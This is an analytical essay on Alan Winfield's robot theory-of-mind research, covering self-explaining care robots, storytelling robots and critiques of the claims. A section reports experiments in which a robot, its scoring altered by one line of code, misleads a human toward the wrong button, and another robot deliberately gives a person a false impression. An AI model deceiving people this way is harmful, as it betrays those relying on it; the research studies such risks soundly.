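The practical use Winfield has in mind involves a human listener. In *You really need to know what your bot(s) are thinking about you*, Winfield (2010) argued that a good companion robot would need an artificial theory of mind for its user, and raised concerns that the user would not understand the robot as well as it understood them. In 2018 he gave the example of an elderly person with a care robot. The designers can give the robot a model of elderly people, or even of this particular person, but she starts with no model of the robot, or with a wrong one based on preconceptions. When the robot does something that makes no sense to her, she trusts it less, and it becomes less useful.

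Winfield proposes that a robot's user should be able to question it. If she asks "why did you just do that?", the robot retrieves its latest action from memory, runs it again and explains it by saying, "I turned left because I didn't want to bump into you." If she asks "what would you do if I fell down?", the robot first has to set up its internal model to match that situation. It then simulates what it would do and tells her. Over time, the answers should help her understand correctly how the robot behaves.

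The consequence engine is well suited to answering the first question. A robot that stores the what-if sequence behind each choice has a record of why it made that choice, so it doesn't need to invent a plausible reason afterwards. The phrase "I didn't want to" is less accurate, because it describes a penalty score as a desire. It may be the clearest wording, but it could also give the user a new misconception about the robot.

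The question about falling is much harder. The robot would need to understand an open-ended description and turn it into a starting state for the simulator. In the rescue experiments, the human model could walk in a straight line and stop, but not fall over. The user is also not a robot of the same kind, so she can't run the answer through a copy of the robot's internal model and has to generalise from what it tells her.

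Winfield returned to this subject in a plenary talk, *Why Did You Just Do That?*, which described work then under way to give social robots the ability to explain themselves, as part of a project called RoboTIPS. The *project information* lists him as co-investigator to Marina Jirotka on a fellowship that ran from March 2019 to February 2024. His role was to oversee the technical development of an "explainer" system and of the Ethical Black Box, which records what a robot does, much like an aircraft's flight recorder.

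The project's public trials focused on the black box. In July 2022, RoboTIPS staged a mock accident in which five volunteers acted out a scene with a Pepper humanoid robot running a predefined behaviour. Two investigators questioned the witnesses, read the robot's logs and correctly worked out its role. The logs helped, but people rather than the robot produced the explanation. Most of the later work on the project's *publications and useful links* page is also about data recorders, accident investigation and standards for transparency. An exception is a 2022 workshop paper in which Lars Kunze and colleagues outline how a robot could answer questions using the episodes stored in its black box.

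Other researchers have tested robots that explain themselves outside the laboratory. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà report a trial showing that a robot can generate explanations automatically and in real time from counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if things had been different. They point out that most earlier research presented explanations, often chosen by hand, in controlled settings. Their question is close to Winfield's "what would you do if?"

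### From Copybots to Storybots

In 2021 Winfield and the psychologist Susan Blackmore adapted the storytelling idea to study culture. They built on earlier experiments with "Copybots", e-puck robots that imitated one another's movements. Blackmore had imagined such robots in her 1999 book *The Meme Machine*.

The Copybots took turns performing short "dances" and watching each other. The watching robot had to infer the moves by tracking the size and position of the other robot's red skirt in its own camera image. The copies were often poor, which the team wanted because errors create variation. In one run with two robots, the first performed a triangle with sides of 15 centimetres, and the second copied it as an angular figure of eight. By chance, the next two copies were accurate, and the figure of eight came to dominate both robots' memories.

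Over many rounds, the dances also became easier for the robots to copy. The team compared robots with no memory, limited memory and unlimited memory. The most stable families of dances appeared with limited memory, which was a less expected result. In one such run, four robots each remembered only their last five dances. Of the 20 dances in memory at the end, 12 were closely related and descended from the same triangle. Winfield and Blackmore suggest that forgetting may help traditions to form.

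The Copybots had no internal model, so they could not predict what a dance would lead to. Their proposed successors, "Storybots", would be NAO robots with a consequence engine. They would move around a shared space and tell each other what-if sequences when they met. Mishearing would alter the stories, as poor eyesight had altered the Copybots' dances. The experimenters would have to adjust speech volume and microphone sensitivity so that stories changed in retelling but didn't turn into noise.

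Each robot could also have a long-term memory for its own experiences, its what-if sequences and the stories it had heard, along with who told them. Winfield and Blackmore consider three ways for it to choose which story to tell:

- **At random.** Some stories might still come to dominate, simply because the robots happened to pick them and repeat them accurately.
- **By danger.** The robot runs its remembered stories through its engine and tells the one with the worst outcome, which spreads warnings.
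- **By teller.** The robot favours stories from a robot whose stories the others retell most often, or whose stories it judges to have the most impact.

Choosing stories by danger would probably help some errors spread. If a robot misheard a harmless story as a dangerous one, the story would be more likely to be passed on, so the group could end up with more alarming stories than its surroundings justified. This would be worth testing, and the experimenters could trace how it happened because they can replay any story in any robot's internal model.

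If robots choose stories by who tells them, one robot might become an "elder" whose stories carry special weight. Winfield and Blackmore also propose that when two robots meet, each waits for a random number of seconds, and the robot whose timer runs out first tells its story. A robot that meets a prestigious storyteller could add a few seconds to its own timer, which they call a "deference" value. The appearance of an elder would then not be much of a discovery, since the designers would have programmed the deference. It would be more interesting to see which robot became the elder and whether its stories were more accurate than the others'.

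Winfield and Blackmore's most ambitious suggestion is that each robot could develop an artificial "narrative self". Winfield argued in 2012 that people feel they are the same person over time because they remember the story of their lives. Storybots in the same arena would have different encounters and hear different stories, so each would soon have a unique memory. A unique memory means little by itself, since two aircraft flight recorders also have different histories. The idea becomes more substantial if, as Winfield and Blackmore intend, the memory is part of the robot's internal model and affects what it does and tells next.

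All of this was still a proposal in 2021, with the experiments described as in preparation. Winfield (2017) had already called storytelling a "current project" on his blog. In March 2022 he told Nautilus that the team would have had some results if the pandemic had not closed the laboratory for most of a year or more. *Towards robots with common sense* (Winfield, 2024) still described storytelling as current work, alongside the safety and ethics experiments his group had completed.

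## Whether the robots have a theory of mind

Winfield does not claim that any of his robots has a full theory of mind. He claims that the experiments, taken together, show several components of one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict the actions of oneself and of other agents.
2. A simulation of oneself and others is a machine analogue of mental representation, which child psychologists regard as a key part of theory of mind.
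3. The robots simulate themselves and others, and they act on the results.
4. The robots therefore show components of theory of mind.

The components of theory of mind that Winfield names include reasoning about others' intentions and false beliefs, revising a belief about another agent, and inferring its goals. The storytelling robots would add explanation if they were built.

Winfield concedes that the robots do not know about minds, and arguably "do not know about anything". They have no emotions and do not model anybody else's. He is also sure that none of them would pass the tests that Premack and Woodruff gave a chimpanzee in 1978. The chimpanzee watched films of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and had to pick the photograph that showed the solution. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists responded to this evidence by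 saying that chimpanzees have no theory of mind, and returned to the question only later.

Winfield's most important concession is that he saw the link to theory of mind only in hindsight. An experiment designed to test for theory of mind would include a condition in which a robot that models minds behaves differently from one that models only movement. The corridor, pedestrian and main rescue experiments have no such condition. The imitation work did have one, the control in which the demonstrator had orders to take a detour that the obstacles would have forced it to take anyway. The imitator did not take those orders into account.

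It is also hard to say how close the robots are to a full theory of mind, even if they have some "components" of it. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield judged his robots' ethics on a four-step scale by the philosopher James Moor: machines that merely have ethical effects, machines designed to avoid bad effects, machines that can reason about ethics, and full ethical agents that can justify their judgements. He put the rescue robot on the third step and saw a "huge gulf" before the fourth. He offers no such scale for theory of mind.

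### Movement and belief

The first premise makes the conclusion easy to reach. A car that brakes because a pedestrian is about to step into its path has predicted another agent's action, but few people would credit the car with a theory of mind. The definition also requires explaining actions, and the completed experiments include little of this. When Winfield sums up what they demonstrate, he mentions only the ability to "predictively model the actions of both self and other agents". The imitator perhaps comes closest to explaining an action, because it looks for goals that would make the demonstrator's route reasonable.

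Winfield's defence is that people often do no better with strangers, and he cites Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár, who in 1995 modelled pedestrians as if forces were pushing them. He is probably right about pedestrians, but this only means that people can get down a corridor without using the theory of mind they still have. If a stranger looks up and waves, you change your prediction. The corridor robot has no other kind of prediction to change to, because its designers assumed that nobody in the corridor was paying attention.

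One way to separate the two abilities is to imagine two agents in the same place, moving in the same way, only one of whom knows about the hole ahead. A robot that has to make the same prediction for both doesn't use their beliefs, however accurate its predictions are. The corridor robot and the rescuer in its basic form both fail this test.

Winfield objects to a test of this kind because nobody agrees on what mental states are, even in people, and because most people don't think robots have any. He still allows that a robot can have machine versions of the simple ones: a belief that the path to the left is safe, a desire to recharge when the battery is low, an intention to reach a certain position. Such states are never labelled in the experiments, but he thinks it is proper to say that the robots predict or infer their own and others' beliefs, desires and intentions.

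It seems fair to describe the robot's own states in mental terms, because a stored prediction that the left is safe steers the robot much as a belief would. The claim that it infers the mental states of others is less convincing. In Winfield's example, the rescuer infers that a proxy human is "unaware of danger", but it would reach that conclusion about any proxy human, because its designers made unawareness the default.

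Winfield states the second premise as a condition ("if we accept" the analogy) and doesn't argue for it at length. The robot has a representation of another robot, but psychologists who make representation central to theory of mind mean the understanding that *other people* represent the world. *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, by Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, defines the representational kind of theory of mind as the understanding that mental states can represent reality faithfully or misrepresent it. A model of where another robot is and how fast it is going includes nothing about how that robot represents the world, accurately or not.

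### Where the model comes from

The third premise is true, but the programmers gave the robots their models of others. That alone doesn't rule out a theory of mind, since innate rules would also be ready-made. The range of the model matters more. A child can understand that someone wants a banana or a toy, even someone she has never met, while the e-puck can model only other e-pucks that run one particular program.

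Some rival systems share this weakness. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes Winfield's model alongside one by Chris Baker and colleagues, which treats theory of mind as Bayesian inference. An observer infers an agent's most likely beliefs, desires and perceptions from its actions. Unlike Winfield's model, Baker's represents beliefs explicitly, but the observer has to know in advance exactly which decision model the agent uses. The inference can also require a lot of computation.

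Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues avoided this in 2018 with *Machine Theory of Mind*, in which one simulated agent watches others and learns to predict what they will do. Winfield classes this as theory theory, because the observer learns the rules behind the behaviour. The observer also passed a version of the Sally and Anne test on a grid, by predicting that an agent would head for an object's old position if the object had moved without the agent seeing it. This is much closer to what psychologists require than anything Winfield's robots did, although it happened in a tiny simulated world.

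In 2002, Brian Scassellati started with more basic abilities, which infants have at about four months. He gave MIT's humanoid robot Cog ways to direct its visual attention, find faces, track eyes and tell animate things from inanimate ones. These abilities don't amount to understanding beliefs, but they address the problem of how a robot detects an agent in front of it, which Winfield's group left to the tracking system.

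Winfield is cautious about whether success with identical robots carries over to people. All his experiments used robots of a single type, and he writes that you can understand your partner much better than your cat. In reply, he draws on Jesse Gray and Cynthia Breazeal, who argue that people and robots both have to sense and act in a physical world with a body. A robot can therefore model a person at the basic level of actions and their consequences.

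That is plausible for falling into holes, but less plausible when it comes to reasons. Winfield's own example of a care robot suggests this, since he falls back on theory theory for real people by expecting the robot to have a built-in theory of elderly people.

Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind* uses the example of a couple running towards a lift as its doors close to illustrate the difficulty. Winfield thinks simulation will help robots to infer what such people want. A robot could perhaps test whether the couple want to catch the lift by simulating itself with that goal and checking whether it would hurry too. But it would first have to come up with the goal, and the imitator could choose only among positions on the floor.

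### The false-belief test

False belief is the hardest case. Winfield suggests that the pedestrian experiment "arguably" demonstrates it, because each robot in a dance wrongly predicts that the other will go straight on. If a prediction can count as a belief, each robot does have a false one. But the Sally and Anne test checks whether a child recognises that Sally has a false belief, and neither robot represents the other as mistaken.

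To do that, robot A would have to run B's engine as well as its own, including B's assumption that A will go straight on. A could then predict that B was about to turn into its path. There might have been enough time for this. In the corridor experiment, the engine had time for about 30 simulations per round, and the real robots needed only about nine. Simulating B's options as well as A's own would take about 18. The pure simulation mode would allow this, but the pedestrian robots didn't use it. If both had used it, they could still have got in each other's way, since each would have treated the other as using the simpler model.

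The rescuer's warning comes closer, because the rescuer can treat two proxy humans on the same path differently if only one has acknowledged the warning. However, the "responsible" label records only the acknowledgement, not where the proxy human thinks the danger is. If the hole moved after the proxy human replied, the proxy human would have out-of-date information, like Sally, and might walk into the hole. As Winfield describes the switch, the rescuer would not step in.

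Passing a false-belief test would not settle whether a robot has a theory of mind either. When an object can be in only two places, a robot could pass by following the rule that anyone who didn't see the object move will look in the wrong place. The robot would need a record of who saw what, which Winfield's robots don't keep, but it would not need to represent what anyone believes.

### Misleading someone

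Winfield also points to deception, which several researchers treat as a sign of theory of mind. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield had two NAO robots play something like a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. The arena had two "buttons" on the floor, and only one robot, the assistant, knew which was correct. The other, standing in for a human, walked towards one of them. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either.

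It scored each outcome with the NAO rescuer's formula, so a player scored higher the further they ended up from the wrong button. One line of code determined whose score counted. The team ran each combination three times.

| Version | What it maximises | Human heads for correct button | Human heads for wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
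| Competitive | Its own score | Goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Goes to the correct button |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Winfield describes the altered robot as "mendacious", but only the aggressive version misleads anyone. The competitive one just gets there first. The changed line affects only the scoring, so all three versions predict the human the same way, and the aggressive robot can't have any more theory of mind than the helpful one.

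The robots share a rule that the human will go wherever the robot points. Vanderelst and Winfield describe this in terms of belief, writing that the human assumes the robot is indicating the correct button, but the program only needs to predict where the human will move. It would make the same prediction about a player who had seen where the ball was, or one whom the robot had already tricked five times. So a robot can mislead someone without a model of their beliefs, as long as it has a reliable rule for predicting what they will do.

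Gray and Breazeal's robot is a better candidate for having a theory of mind than Winfield's own robots. As Winfield describes their 2014 experiment, the robot simulates its possible actions and how a person is likely to perceive them, then chooses actions that give the person a false idea of what it is doing. The robot therefore predicts what the person will believe, which depends on what they can see. Winfield calls the experiment "very elegant" and counts it as simulation theory, so the limits of his own robots are not inherent to simulation.

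The shell game supports Winfield's point, made in a footnote, that having a theory of mind does not make an agent ethical. It also changed his and Vanderelst's advice. In their 2016 preprint, they still advocated ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. In the published version, they conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about whether safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, should be able to make ethical decisions at all.

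### What newer tests measure

Much of the later argument about machine theory of mind concerns language models. In 2023 Michal Kosinski argued that the ability may have emerged in them spontaneously, and Tomer Ullman replied that trivial alterations to the tasks made them fail. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) raised a similar doubt about using them to help robots deal with people. Those models are long out of date, so the dispute tells us little about what current ones can do.

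In a test like the one about Sally, the tester describes a situation in words and asks what somebody in it thinks or will do. A language model can answer correctly about Sally's belief without tracking anyone's movements. Winfield's robots predicted real movements in time to act on them, but no experimenter asked them about a belief. A good score on one kind of test is therefore no evidence of success on the other.

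*Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws another distinction, between reasoning about minds when prompted and doing so unprompted. The consequence engine is unprompted in a modest sense, since it makes new predictions every half second without being asked, but its designers decided in advance what it should predict.

Researchers are still working on the definition that Winfield found missing in 2018, as the title of *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) indicates. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) questions the whole approach by challenging its assumption that hidden mental states cause behaviour. On this view, understanding others means inferring their mental states, and making a robot understandable means revealing its own. The paper instead treats understanding as something that people and robots achieve together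 as they interact.

This criticism barely applies to the corridor robot, which infers no hidden states. It applies more to Winfield's plan for robots that explain their actions by reporting their internal reasons. Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that the benefit of Winfield's kind of simulation is that the system can explain why it did something. That benefit is a reason to build such robots even if they don't have a theory of mind.

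Winfield wrote on his blog that theory of mind is not consciousness but is "deeply implicated" in it, and he told Nautilus in 2022 that he would like to think his work on artificial theory of mind is a step towards machine consciousness. None of these tests could confirm that, because they measure what a system predicts and not whether it experiences anything. When Nautilus asked how anyone would know they had built a conscious machine, Winfield repeated what Owen Holland, an early researcher in the field, had once told him, which was that we wouldn't know but might learn something interesting on the way.
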